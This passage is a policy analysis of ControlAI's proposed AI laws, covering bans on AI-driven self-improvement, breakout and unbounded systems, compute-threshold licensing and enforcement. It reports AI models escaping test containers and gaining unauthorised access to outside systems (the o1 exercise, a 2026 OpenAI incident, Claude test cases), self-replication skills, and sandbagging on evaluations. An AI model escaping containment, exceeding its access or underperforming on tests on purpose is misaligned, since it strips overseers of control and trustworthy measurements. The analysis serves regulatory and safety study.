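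Anthropic has a second measure that comes closer to the ban's wording. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development with people supervising, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to make the ratings, so Claude helped judge its own share of the work.

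In the same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built what it calls an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, working under human direction while people set the research priorities. OpenAI based the claim on its own measurements. Help Net Security, a technology news site, reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

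All of these figures are self-reported, and companies have reasons to exaggerate, since a high level of automation impresses investors and recruits. But the 2024 ban would prohibit these practices even if the figures were greatly exaggerated. If Claude actually led only 10% of the research, it would still have a major role in developing its successor on any ordinary reading of the phrase.

The same figures are much weaker evidence under the bill. If engineers specified the design of every piece of code that Claude writes, the 80% figure would be compatible with full compliance. Work that Claude leads is more likely to violate the bill, although "supervise" could mean anything from approving each plan to reading a weekly summary. OpenAI's intern might also violate it. People choose the intern's tasks, but a system that works on a problem for days must choose some of its methods along the way,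 and the bill requires prior approval of methods at each material stage. People who intervene because a task has gone wrong have not approved the work in advance by doing so.

The ban may apply more to OpenAI's plans than to its current practice. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* describes this goal as recursive self-improvement, which it defines as AI systems improving other AIs "without human involvement". The bill forbids pursuing that objective, so a company's announcement of such a goal would be part of the evidence against it.

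The companies' figures would be better than nothing as a legal milestone, but they measure how much work AI does, while the Institute for Security and Technology's definition of self-improvement also requires each improved system to make further improvements. A company could automate half of its research without the gains compounding. The figures also change quickly. If a law had set its threshold at 10% of research led by AI, with an inspection every February, the inspector would have found Anthropic under 1% in February 2026. The company would have been at 26% by August, half a year before the next inspection. Anthropic would also have a strong reason to define "leads" more narrowly once a legal duty depended on the figure.

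### What compliance would have cost in 2024, and what it would cost now

If AI wrote only a few per cent of the code at a company like Anthropic when ControlAI proposed the ban, engineers could have written that part themselves with little delay. The ban would have disrupted training more, because developers already relied on networks that scored other networks' answers. So the critic who called the rule onerous in 2024 was right about training.

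By 2026 the ban would also have a large effect on programming. If AI wrote 80% of a company's code, and its engineers wrote no more without AI than they do now, output would fall to a fifth. The actual loss would be smaller, because engineers who no longer had to instruct and check Claude would write more code. Anthropic's engineers report a fourfold gain in productivity, which implies that output would fall to about a quarter, though the reported gain is probably too high. If the companies have exaggerated how much they have automated, they would lose correspondingly less by giving it up.

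The ban would still require these companies to overhaul how they work. They would need to separate the software that trains models from their other software, keep AI from writing much of the training software, and hire people to write it instead. Engineers could still use Claude to build a billing system or a website, since neither is a found system. But large companies reuse many components across their software, so a tool that an agent wrote to process website data might later be used to process training data.

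No company is likely to give up its coding agents alone. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's view that slowing the technology would "likely be a good thing" if it could be done effectively. ControlAI notes that Anthropic did not call for a pause, and that its co-founder Jack Clark told CNN the company would keep building. A company that gave up its agents while its competitors kept theirs would fall behind without making the world much safer. This supports a law that applies to every developer, but not necessarily one as broad as the 2024 ban.

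The bill would be easier to obey, because companies could keep their agents and put people in charge of the plans. Outsiders can't calculate how much easier, since the companies don't publish how often an agent chooses a design before anyone approves it. The bill would mainly require better records if people already approve most designs, but it would slow research considerably if they mostly review finished work.

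Judging by these figures, a government that wanted a standing rule should probably start by banning AI agents from leading research. This practice is closest to the loop that ControlAI fears, and until early 2026 such agents did almost none of Anthropic's research. Banning it would undo months of change, compared with more than a year for a ban on AI-written training code. The rule could leave out the scoring networks, because they have been part of ordinary training since before the plan and have not produced an intelligence explosion. If the share of research that Claude leads keeps rising at the 2026 rate of about four percentage points a month, banning AI-led research will soon be as disruptive as banning AI-written training code.

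## What do the bans on breakout and on unbounded AI require?

The bans on breakout and on unbounded AI govern what a system can do, unlike the ban on AIs improving AIs, which governs how a company builds it. A company whose engineers wrote all their own training code would still have to obey the first two bans. ControlAI wants a regulator to enforce them even against models too small to need a licence. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, governments agreed to identify limits on unacceptable risk, and ControlAI presents the two bans as those limits.

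### What counts as breakout

Breakout happens when an AI system leaves the computing environment its operators placed it in, or gains access they did not give it. The environment may be a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one) or a set of accounts with limited permissions.

In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, Miotti gave an example from OpenAI's tests of its o1 model. OpenAI reported in September 2024 that it had given o1 a computer security exercise that a fault made impossible to solve as intended. The model gained access outside the exercise and used it to reach the solution, but it never left the server. Miotti acknowledged that people disagree about whether this was a breakout, which is why he wants independent inspectors to decide such cases under fixed rules.

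Miotti would put the burden of proof on the company. It would have to build an environment that the system cannot leave, and show that it is not deliberately developing a system able to escape. A company that discovers by accident that its system can escape would have to remove or constrain that ability. If it could do neither, Miotti says, the system "shouldn't be around". Discovery alone would therefore not be an offence. If it were, companies would have a reason not to look for the ability.

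Miotti's interviewer wondered whether companies needed such a rule, since a hedge fund whose trading model exceeded its limits would already be in legal trouble. Miotti answered that a company can gain in the short term by giving a system more access, because the system can then do more work. He thought legal liability would strengthen the incentive to be careful, but he did not want to rely on it while companies were competing.

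### Ability or act

ControlAI has worded its ban on breakout in several ways. The 2024 plan prohibits AIs "capable of" breaking out, and the brief for lawmakers requires that systems "must not be able to escape". ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), a submission to the US government, changed this to "must not escape". The change may be accidental, because the same submission lists breakout among the "dangerous AI capabilities" that a regulator should prohibit. Under the Direct Institutional Plan, companies would have to demonstrate that an AI "will not use forbidden capabilities" before they run it.

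The 2024 wording bans a model that could escape, even if it has never tried. The American wording allows the model until it escapes, when the harm may already have happened. Under the Direct Institutional Plan, the company could keep the model if it proved that the model would never use the ability. That may be harder to prove than either the ability or an escape, because it means predicting the model's behaviour in situations that nobody has tested.

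A ban on the ability to break out suits ControlAI's purpose best, because the breakout condition is meant to protect the plan's other limits. ControlAI has kept this approach in its UK bill. Out-Law News reports that the bill covers systems that threaten national security through their "capability" to circumvent or subvert human authorities.

Both the brief and the American submission forbid an AI from accessing external systems "even with authorisation" if the regulator considers the extent of the access unsafe. Neither document exempts authorised security testing. A regulator could decide that a limited test was safe, but a security firm with the operator's permission would have no right to continue if the regulator decided otherwise.

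### Bounding a system before it runs

A system that never escapes can still do harm through what it tells people. If Anyone Builds It's *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online companion to a book on the dangers of superintelligence, gives the example of asking a contained superintelligence to invent a new technology. The people who built the invention could not check that it did only what they had asked for. A rule against escape would not prevent this harm, but a limit on the system's abilities could.

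Bounding an AI system means establishing, before it runs, what it will and will not be able to do under stated conditions. Miotti compares this with designing a nuclear power plant, whose engineers calculate in advance how it might fail and how much pressure it can withstand. Developers can already have similar confidence about some AI systems. If a developer trains a network only on medical images to detect cancer, and gives it no way to run code, the developer can be fairly sure that it will not hack anything. Miotti thinks the same is true of AlphaFold, as long as nobody connects it to tools that extend what it can do.

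Developers of general models cannot do this, because they learn what a model can do only after training it. Miotti thinks they could bound general systems in principle, perhaps with better interpretability (the study of how a network works inside), but that this "just hasn't been done". He is less hopeful about bounding a full superintelligence.

He would require a developer to address each ability that a country considers dangerous or illegal, such as helping to make biological weapons or revealing classified information about nuclear weapons. The developer would not have to account for everything the model can do. It could choose its method, such as showing that the training data contained no chemistry and that the model had not worked any out from the rest of the data.

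A list makes the task more manageable, but it can only include dangers that someone has thought of. Mateusz's *Bounded AI might be viable* quotes Adam Shimi, who uses "unbounded" for an impact on the world whose size is unknown. A model could pass every test on the regulator's list and still have an unbounded impact in Shimi's sense.

### The safety justification

The safety justification, which ControlAI's later documents call a safety case, is the policy that enforces the condition on unbounded AI. Other industries have long used the term "safety case". The UK Ministry of Defence defines it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment" (quoted in World Economic Forum, 2025). The company writes the argument and the regulator checks it, so a gap in the evidence counts against the company.

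*Safety Cases* (2024) sets out a way to do this for advanced AI. Developers specify the outcomes they must prevent and argue that no part of the system is likely to cause one. They then ask whether the parts could cause one by interacting. A flow chart connects each claim to the arguments beneath it, and developers can attach probabilities to the claims to estimate the overall risk. One type of argument, which Miotti uses for the cancer detector, is that the system cannot cause the harm in any realistic setting.

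The Ministry of Defence's definition also shows why general models are difficult. A cancer detector has one application, but a chatbot has as many as its users can think of, and an argument about one provides little evidence about the others. Many users will also run the chatbot in environments the developer never sees.

ControlAI has also changed its position on when a company needs a safety case. *A Narrow Path* requires one for deployment, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks. Under that definition, a company could train a dangerous model and test it internally without submitting a safety case. The later brief closes this gap by forbidding both development and deployment without one. But development includes training, so a developer would have to make a convincing safety case for a model that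 did not yet exist.

A regulator could ease this difficulty by requiring an argument at each stage. Before training, a company might rely on results from smaller models and on its plans for containment. Before release, it could examine the model itself. A check after release would also be sensible, because dangerous abilities may not appear until people use a system in complex real situations, as the International Center for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* points out.

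### One model under both rules

Suppose a company's general-purpose model can search the web, write and run code, and send emails for users. The internet is part of the model's intended environment, so the company cannot satisfy the breakout rule by keeping it offline. The company would have to specify which sites the model may use, which accounts it may control and what it may buy. Miotti's interviewer asked whether a model with access to a person's accounts might buy computing power for itself. The company would need to rule that out, along with every other way of using permitted access to gain more access.

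| What the company would have to show | Evidence it could offer | Could it prove this now? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's permitted access is safe | A list of its tools and permissions | Partly; the regulator must judge how the model could misuse them |
| The model cannot exceed that access | Failed attempts by testers to make it escape | No; other attempts might succeed |
| The model cannot help with listed dangers, such as biological weapons | Filtered training data, tests and refusals | No; the evidence could only lower the estimated risk |
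| The model has no dangerous abilities that nobody has listed | A theory that predicts abilities from training | No; there is no such theory |

A single escape during testing shows that a model can escape, but a thousand failed attempts show only that those attempts did not work. In an essay preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Designing the DIP*, ControlAI itself criticised organisations that evaluate AI and complained of an "astounding lack of reliability of even the most basic evaluations". Yet a regulator enforcing ControlAI's bans on a general model would have to rely heavily on such evaluations.

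Internet access also defeats Miotti's suggestion about training data. A model that has never been trained on a chemistry textbook could read one online and use its general reasoning to apply it. The company could train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but the International Center for Future Generations' *We have no Science of safe AI* warns that current methods often suppress dangerous abilities without eliminating them. Someone might find a way to restore them.

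So on a strict reading, nobody could prove that this model complies with either ban. A lenient regulator might accept a case built from tests, limited permissions and constant monitoring. Such a case could be a good reason to think the model is safer than its competitors, but it would not bound the model in Miotti's sense.

Researchers are working on stronger forms of proof. *A Framework for Ensuring Robust and Reliable AI Systems*, by Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, proposes "guaranteed safe AI", which would come with quantitative guarantees. One component is a mathematical description of how the system affects the world outside it. Describing an electricity grid this way is a large task, and describing everything a chatbot might influence is a far larger one. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British government research programme on such guarantees, aims for a convincing demonstration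 "in at least one narrow domain", with grid balancing and clinical trials among the candidates. Even if the programme succeeds, its demonstration would fall far short of covering a general model with an email account.

### The escapes of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing security tests broke out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later acknowledged that the models had also accessed four other publicly available services, according to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology.

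The container was supposed to allow the models only limited internet access, for downloading software tools, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office, so the incident closely resembles the worked example. It violated every version of the breakout ban, because the models were able to escape and did so. They also went much further than o1 had in 2024.

It is less clear whether the bans would have prevented the attack. The models were still being tested, so a safety justification required only for deployment would not yet have been due. ControlAI's later version would have required one, but OpenAI would presumably have argued that the container would hold, as it expected, and a regulator with no better information might have accepted that. The attack also involved more than one model, which is a reason to consider interactions between models, as *Safety Cases* does, because a justification that covered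 each model separately could leave out what several might do together.

Requiring proof before a company runs a model raises another difficulty. Testers have to run a model to learn whether it can escape, so the law would need to permit tests under strict containment. OpenAI's failure happened in such a test. A regulator could require stronger containment for models with greater hacking ability and inspect the container before the company used it. Both would be much easier than proving that a general model is bounded.

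Anthropic's review then found three cases since April in which Claude models had reached the internet from test environments and gained unauthorised access to other companies' systems. Lieu's office says they did so through an open path, and a developer could argue that a model that uses an open path has not broken out. ControlAI's wording guards against this defence by forbidding unsafe access to external systems as well as escape.

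The Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* reports on a bill that would let the US Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or restrict dangerous models. ControlAI supports the bill, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. A shutdown order applies to a model that already exists, whereas the two bans are meant to stop a company from running such a model in the first place.

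Self-replication, in which an AI copies itself to other computers and keeps running there, is a more serious form of escape because shutting down the original would no longer be enough to stop it. ControlAI lists unauthorised replication as a separate forbidden ability. In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *RepliBench*, an evaluation of the individual skills that replication requires. The institute tested five leading models and concluded that none yet posed a credible threat, though they succeeded at many of the components and were improving quickly. Those models were much weaker than the models of 2026.

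The evaluation also shows a problem with banning any ability. If a model can do most of the steps in replicating itself but not the whole sequence, a regulator must decide whether it is "capable" of replication. A cautious regulator would set the limit short of the full sequence, because a model that can complete it is already dangerous. ControlAI's brief leaves such thresholds to a safety board within the regulator.

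### Defensive security work

ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan lists hacking among the abilities that countries should prohibit. An AI that finds weaknesses in a bank's software so the bank can fix them needs many of a hacker's skills, and those skills might also help it escape. Banning the ability would therefore take a useful tool from defenders, while criminals and foreign governments outside the law's reach could keep theirs.

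The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sen. Sanders's office describes a US bill that would have an agency supervise the removal of abilities such as "conducting unauthorized cyberattacks". A model that can attack a system with its owner's permission can also attack it without permission, so nobody could remove the second ability and keep the first, which the word "unauthorized" seems to protect for security firms.

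A government could instead restrict who uses such models. Lieu's office says that the US Commerce Department did this with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, using its export powers. Such a restriction keeps the tools from some attackers and leaves them available to defenders. It would not have prevented the July attack, though, because OpenAI was the authorised user and the models acted without anyone directing them.

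The objection is strong enough to justify an exception that requires containment. A security firm might run a model on a copy of a client's software, with no connection to any other system, and have people apply the repairs. The firm would lose some speed and could not test live networks this way. ControlAI's present wording could allow such an exception, since the regulator already decides which kinds of access are unsafe, but writing it into law would give defenders more certainty.

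### A test that no general model can pass

If nobody can bound a general model, the ban on unbounded AI amounts to a ban on general models. Gideon Giftson came close to this conclusion in a 2025 submission to a contest to find faults in the plan. According to Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, he found that the policies on AI abilities "lack technical soundness" and proposed an open moratorium on general AI until the tools for analysing it are adequate.

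Supporters can reply that this is the purpose of the rule, since an aircraft maker would not be exempt from safety calculations because it did not know how to do them. ControlAI told the US government that "tool" or "narrow" AI could serve uses from cancer research to national security without the dangers of general systems, and a strict test would push companies towards such AI. *Basic safety requirements for AI risk management*, an article published by the OECD, supports a similar standard. It concedes that the necessary monitoring and interpretability techniques do not exist, but argues that developers should not build further models until they can meet basic requirements.

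The same article makes a comparison that points to a milder rule. When scientists do not know how deadly or contagious a virus is, they study it in the most secure laboratories, without having to prove it harmless first. Applied to AI, this would let companies study unbounded models under the strictest containment but forbid them to release any.

The reply also fits poorly with the rest of ControlAI's proposals. Its brief proposes licences for training very large models and for building applications on them. If the regulator demanded proof that models are bounded, every general model would fail the test and the licences would have little use. ControlAI has not said how much evidence would be enough, so it is unclear whether today's chatbots would remain legal.

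A legislator who wants a moratorium on general models would do better to vote for one openly, as Giftson suggests. One who wants to ban only the most dangerous systems could keep the safety justification and set a standard of proof for each listed harm, with the strictest standard for models that have both strong hacking skills and internet access.

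## How would the licensing regime limit general intelligence?

ControlAI designed the licences in *A Narrow Path* to enforce the fourth safety condition, the limit on general intelligence. Since nobody can yet measure general intelligence, a regulator would have to rely on two substitutes, how much compute a developer uses to train a model and how well the model does work that people are paid to do. Compute becomes a less reliable substitute every year, as developers learn to train more capable models with the same amount.

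### Three licences

ControlAI gives the figures in its later brief for lawmakers. Governments would turn their AI safety institutes into regulators that issue three separate licences.

| Licence | Who needs it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers who plan to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP | A detailed plan for reducing risks, including how to shut down a system that poses an unacceptable one |
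| Compute | Cloud providers and data centres that operate above 10^17 FLOP per second | Tracking the hardware and checking who the customers are |
| Application | Developers who build on a licensed model | Keeping the modified model within the safety rules; approval is automatic if the application adds no significant abilities |

A company that planned to train a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would need a training licence before it started, and its data centre would need a compute licence. A clinic that later used the model to book appointments would get automatic approval. A competitor that trained a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP would need no training licence, though the bans on breakout and unbounded AI would still apply to it.

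The threshold for data centres, 10^17 FLOP per second, is low enough that about a hundred of the chips companies commonly used for training in 2024 would reach it. At that speed, a data centre needs 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years, to perform 10^25 operations, which is the training threshold. A data centre too small to need a licence would therefore take at least that long to train a model above the training threshold. In his Future of Life Institute interview, Miotti also proposed capping the total computing power of each data centre. Regulators could then calculate how long cheating would take, as arms-control experts do for nuclear weapons.

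A developer with a licence may exceed any of these figures. The brief's training threshold of 10^25 FLOP is 10,000 times the level at which Miotti's 2023 draft treaty would have started regulating training runs, 10^21 FLOP. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares the thresholds that others have chosen. The EU's AI Act also uses 10^25 FLOP to identify models that pose a systemic risk, while President Biden's executive order on AI and a vetoed California bill used 10^26. Proposals for international agreements have mostly started lower, between 10^21 and 10^25. ControlAI has moved from the strict end of that range to the lenient end. Legislators may find a figure that already appears in European law easier to accept.

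The licences would limit general intelligence only if the regulator refused some applications, and ControlAI has not published the grounds for refusal. An applicant would have to match the safety commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit, but those concern how a company handles risks, so it could meet them while planning a model far more capable than any before it. The firm limit is the separate ban on superintelligence. The licences mainly give the regulator advance notice of the projects most likely to break that ban.

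ControlAI mentions general intelligence benchmarks alongside the compute thresholds but gives no scores. The regulator's safety board could revise the thresholds with advice from a group of scientists. ControlAI's UK brief proposes the same licences and figures, with the AI Security Institute as the regulator.

### Why count compute?

Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Developers can calculate how much compute they will use before training a model, but its abilities become clear only afterwards. A few companies supply the chips that provide compute, so governments can find and count the chips and restrict access to them. Scholefield and colleagues describe a compute threshold as an "initial filter" for models that might pose a high risk. The Institute for Law & AI, in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, likewise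 recommends using a threshold to trigger further scrutiny and providing a way to update it.

ControlAI's choice of 10^25 FLOP has some basis. According to *Close the Gates* (2023), a paper that argues against building superhuman general-purpose AI, that amount is about enough for a model to perform a significant range of basic intellectual tasks, including reasoning. If so, the threshold roughly marks where general ability begins, which leaves a margin of unknown size below superintelligence.

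The unit is inexact. *Close the Gates* notes that the performance of AI hardware can vary tenfold depending on the chip's design and arithmetic precision. A law would have to specify how to count, or a company might choose whichever method kept it below the threshold.

Other measures also have problems. A model's number of parameters tends to rise with training compute, but a regulator can monitor compute more easily. The amount and quality of the training data also matter, but Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who think nobody has an objective way to measure them. *A Narrow Path* seems more hopeful about data and mentions plans for further work on it.

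Miotti calls compute the best available proxy, but it does not show which abilities a model will have, so he wants a second way to bring models under the licensing regime.

### Testing AI against remote workers

Miotti's second trigger, which he proposed in the Future of Life Institute interview, is an AI outperforming remote workers on the same tasks. The regulator would treat such an AI as if it had crossed a compute threshold. This is meant to cover models that become much more generally capable because of a new algorithm while their training compute stays below the threshold.

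He distrusts the usual benchmarks, many of which are sets of exam questions. Developers optimise their models for these tests and sometimes train on the questions, so a high score may mean little. He thinks harder questions don't solve the problem, because the results still mainly rank AIs against each other, while a regulator needs to know how they compare with people. He wants governments to develop the new tests, with economists helping to design careful studies, and he expects the early versions to be crude.

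Remote work is a sensible basis for the test, since it covers many occupations and an AI can receive and return it in the same form as a person does. But the threshold seems too high. An AI that outperformed remote workers at most of their work would come close to meeting Miotti's definition of superintelligence, so the regulator would be asking for a licence application for a model that the plan bans. To give useful warning, the test would have to require a licence earlier, for instance when an AI matched remote workers on a modest share of the tasks.

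The test also comes after training, whereas the compute threshold applies before training, when the regulator can still demand precautions. A developer that crossed only the performance threshold would already have the model, and might have trained it without any of the plans that a licence requires. Testing partly trained versions of models just below the compute threshold would reduce this problem, but would place some burden on companies whose models turned out to be ordinary.

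The scores would be uncertain too. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in a task's wording can significantly change a model's result, and that the UK's AI Security Institute does not think evaluations can certify a system as safe. They also describe an argument by a researcher named Righetti that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. If so, the remote-worker test would work better as a trigger for licensing than as a final judgement, since a misleadingly high score would only require the developer to apply for a licence.

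Misleadingly low scores are the greater worry. A company that wanted to avoid a licence might train its model to underperform on tests, a practice known as sandbagging. Gideon Giftson's 2025 critique of the plan raised sandbagging among other problems, according to a reviewer's comment preserved on Longterm Wiki. Independent testers could make sandbagging harder by trying to draw out the model's best performance, but they would need full access to the model and enough time.

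### How long would a compute threshold last?

The table shows how long the largest data centre that needs no licence would take to train a model that needs 10^25 FLOP today, if algorithms improve threefold or sixfold a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite the threefold rate. The sixfold rate is an illustration between that estimate and the tenfold one they list.

| Years from now | Compute needed at threefold | Training time | Compute needed at sixfold | Training time |
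|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 3.2 years | 10^25 | 3.2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 13 months | 1.7 × 10^24 | 6 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 4 months | 2.8 × 10^23 | 1 month |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^22 | 5 days | 1.3 × 10^21 | 4 hours |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10^20 | 28 minutes | 1.7 × 10^17 | 2 seconds |

After five years at the slower rate, a developer could train the equivalent of today's licensed model in less than a week, in a data centre too small to need a licence. Cheating this way today would take three years.

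The trend cannot continue indefinitely. If the compute needed fell sixfold a year for 20 years, training the model would take about 2.7 × 10^9 operations, fewer than the number of parameters in many of today's models. Training has to adjust each parameter many times, so progress must slow well before then. It is not known when this will happen, and the later rows of the table are much less reliable than the earlier ones.

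A model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today is not a superintelligence, so the more important question is when a superintelligence could be trained below the threshold. If the compute required kept falling by a factor of three each year, it would fall by a factor of 3.5 billion in 20 years. A fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP would then stay below what superintelligence requires for all 20 years only if building one with today's algorithms would take more than 3.5 × 10^34 FLOP. If it would take 10^28 FLOP, a thousand times the threshold, a developer could build one without a training licence in a little over six years.

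*Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, which Leahy and Alfour wrote for ControlAI, cites an estimate that GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, may have cost about $43,000 to train, and that an equivalent model now costs about $73. The cost therefore fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Some of this fall came from cheaper computing rather than better algorithms, so the example suggests that algorithmic progress is less than threefold a year. However, GPT-2 was tiny by current standards, and algorithmic progress seems to have helped large models more. For example, the transformer's advantage over an older network design was about sixfold in training runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold in runs 30 times larger.

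### What monitoring data centres would miss

When ControlAI announced its plan, a forum user who had written a rival one argued that the main weakness of "A Narrow Path" was that regulating and monitoring large data centres does not easily stop people from improving algorithms.

This objection is strong because an algorithm is knowledge. An inspector can count chips, but a better training method may exist only in a few researchers' heads until someone uses it, and it may spread through a published paper or when a researcher changes jobs. Leahy and Alfour make a similar point in arguing against a ban on new data centres in the US. They write that a company that could not build would spend its money on algorithms, and that existing data centres could then run increasingly powerful models, "potentially including ASI" (artificial superintelligence). ControlAI does not support the building ban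 they are arguing against, but their argument applies equally to a licensing regime that counts chips.

Researchers find better algorithms largely by experiment, and experiments need compute. If the most valuable improvements appear only in large runs, as the transformer's growing advantage suggests, controlling large data centres would also slow algorithmic progress. This argument is weaker because the licences do not restrict experiments. A developer needs a training licence for a model that exceeds 10^25 FLOP, but could train a thousand experimental models with 10^22 FLOP each without one. The data centre's owner would have to know who the customer was, but the compute licence does not limit what the customer may try to discover.

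The compute that models such as o1 use while answering questions poses a further difficulty for a system built on training thresholds. Miotti said in an interview that it challenges such a system but does not invalidate it, because the plan does not rely on compute alone. Scholefield and colleagues report that experts disagree about whether a threshold should count this compute.

ControlAI's application licence partly addresses abilities gained by using more compute for each answer. If a developer greatly increased the compute a licensed model used per answer, it might be adding significant abilities, in which case approval would not be automatic. But the application licence covers only products built on licensed models. A company could train a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, run it for hours on each problem, and never need a training or application licence unless a performance test flagged the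 model.

One way to close this gap is to count all the compute that contributed to an answer. Keep the Future Human, a comparable proposal, counts the compute a model uses to answer and the compute that went into its training, its data and its input. If another AI produced any of these, that AI's compute counts too. The count stops only where a person has significantly changed the material.

Suppose a developer uses 10^23 FLOP to train a small model on answers from a large model that took 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The small model falls far below ControlAI's threshold. Under the wider tally it would exceed the threshold, because the large model's training helped determine what the small one learned. The wider tally would therefore cover one of the cases that the wording of the ban on AIs improving AIs leaves unclear. It would also bring back the problem of judging how much a person contributed, since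 a company could ask employees to edit the large model's answers and claim that the edits were significant. Keeping this tally would be much harder than counting the operations in a single training run.

### Could the regulator keep up?

The obvious response to better algorithms is to lower the training threshold. To keep a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today inside the licensing regime, the safety board would have to divide the threshold by three each year, or by six at the faster rate. Miotti's 2023 draft treaty provided for one review a year, so the threshold would be three to six times too high by the time of each review. Scholefield and colleagues cite Heim and Koessler's suggestion that regulators might revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. The threshold would then be only about 20% too high before each review at the slower rate, and 35% at the faster one.

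The board would need to know how fast algorithms were improving, but the companies with the best algorithms keep them secret. A training licence could require developers to disclose their methods, but a developer below the threshold would not need one, and might be the one that makes the breakthrough. Lowering the threshold also does nothing by itself about models that already exist. If the board cut the threshold from 10^25 to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a model trained the previous year with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would be above the new threshold. ControlAI has not specified whether the model's developer would then need a licence. If the developer had published the model's parameters, anyone could have a copy.

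Lower thresholds would also reach many more people. If the training threshold fell threefold a year, it would be about 4 × 10^22 FLOP after five years. To preserve the three-year margin against cheating, the board would have to lower the threshold for data centres by the same factor, to about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. A single leading AI chip already exceeds that, so the regulator would be licensing the owners of individual chips. According to Longterm Wiki, Giftson proposed overseeing chips from their manufacture onwards, which such a regulator might need to do. Giftson also found that the licensing framework lacked equity. It would become less fair if a university laboratory had to prepare the same application as a company worth billions.

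The ban on AIs improving AIs also helps by slowing the improvement that the thresholds have to keep up with. If people did most of the research behind the threefold estimate, the ban might hold progress near that rate when AI help would otherwise have doubled it to sixfold a year. After five years, training today's 10^25 FLOP model would then take 4.1 × 10^22 FLOP instead of 1.3 × 10^21, or 32 times as much, which would give the regulator considerably more time. But even under a perfectly enforced ban, human researchers could cut the requirement 243-fold in those five years, so the ban answers only part of the forum critic's objection.

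A government that wanted to address the whole problem would have to restrict research on algorithms, whoever does it. The separate treaty proposal *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* does this while trying to preserve access to safe, current AI applications. ControlAI's UK bill might allow something similar, because ministers could presumably add a particular line of human research to its list of forbidden objectives. Such a restriction would limit what scientists may study and publish, which is a much greater intrusion than licensing data centres.

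The compute thresholds in "A Narrow Path" may not need to last for 20 years, because a regulator could replace them once the plan's new science of intelligence provides a direct measure. If the thresholds had to fall threefold a year, frequent revisions might keep them useful for around five years before they reached the level of individual chips. The new science would have to produce something usable within those five years, and the plan allows it much longer. A government that adopted the licences should therefore start work on the remote-worker test immediately, because the test would have to replace the thresholds while the science was still immature.

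## Who would detect a breach, and what would follow?

The plan makes one national regulator responsible for enforcing both the compute limits and the ban on AIs improving AIs. The regulator would have a fair chance of noticing an illegal training run in progress. To catch a laboratory whose AI agents were writing its training code, it would depend mostly on the laboratory's own records and on employees willing to talk.

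### The regulator's powers

Under the plan, each country's AI regulator would need enough independence from political decisions, because a government that hopes to lead the world in AI has a reason to overlook a breach by its own best laboratory. That independence seems least likely in one-party states such as China.

The regulator's mildest sanction would be to stop a training run. It could close a whole project, revoke a licence permanently, have the responsible team dismissed and prosecute individuals. In an extreme case, it could dissolve the company and auction its assets. Under ControlAI's later brief for lawmakers, the regulator could also delete a developer's AI systems, and under ControlAI's UK brief, it could order the shutdown of a model or an application.

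The threat of losing a licence would probably be the main deterrent. A company that cannot train above 10^25 FLOP soon falls behind, and a regulator can usually suspend a licence on less proof than a criminal court requires. If a company were dissolved, an auction of its assets could pass a forbidden model, and the code used to build it, to the highest bidder. The regulator would have to delete both before the sale, which would remove much of the company's value to buyers.

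The regulator can't use any of these sanctions unless it can carry out inspections. An inspector checking the compute limits mainly needs access to a building and its records, but one checking the self-improvement ban would need to read private code, copy experiment records and question staff without their managers present. Laboratories regard that code as one of their most valuable secrets, so a law that compelled them to show it would also have to keep it from their competitors.

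### What companies would have to do

The plan expects developers to monitor themselves before anyone inspects them. It draws on the drug and nuclear industries, where companies have oversight committees, review boards and compliance training to meet their legal obligations. The comparison is imperfect because a drug maker that ignores its review board may be sued by injured patients, while a laboratory that lets agents write its training code gets a better model sooner and hurts nobody visibly. According to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), companies may be strongly motivated to automate their own work once agents can do it. An internal committee would have to resist that pressure with little outside help.

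Cloud providers would check their customers and build in a way to shut down a customer's model. The providers' records would be useful because the developer does not control them, but a company that owns its data centres would be reporting on itself.

The plan would also use controls built into the chips. *The AI regulator's toolbox* describes these as features that let someone verify or control how the owner uses the hardware. Researchers are working on chip odometers, for instance, which would keep a running count of a chip's use. Designers would make such features resistant to tampering, and could add privacy protections so that the regulator never sees the user's code or data. Companies would accept the controls more easily with those protections, but the regulator would then know how much a company had computed without knowing what it was working on.

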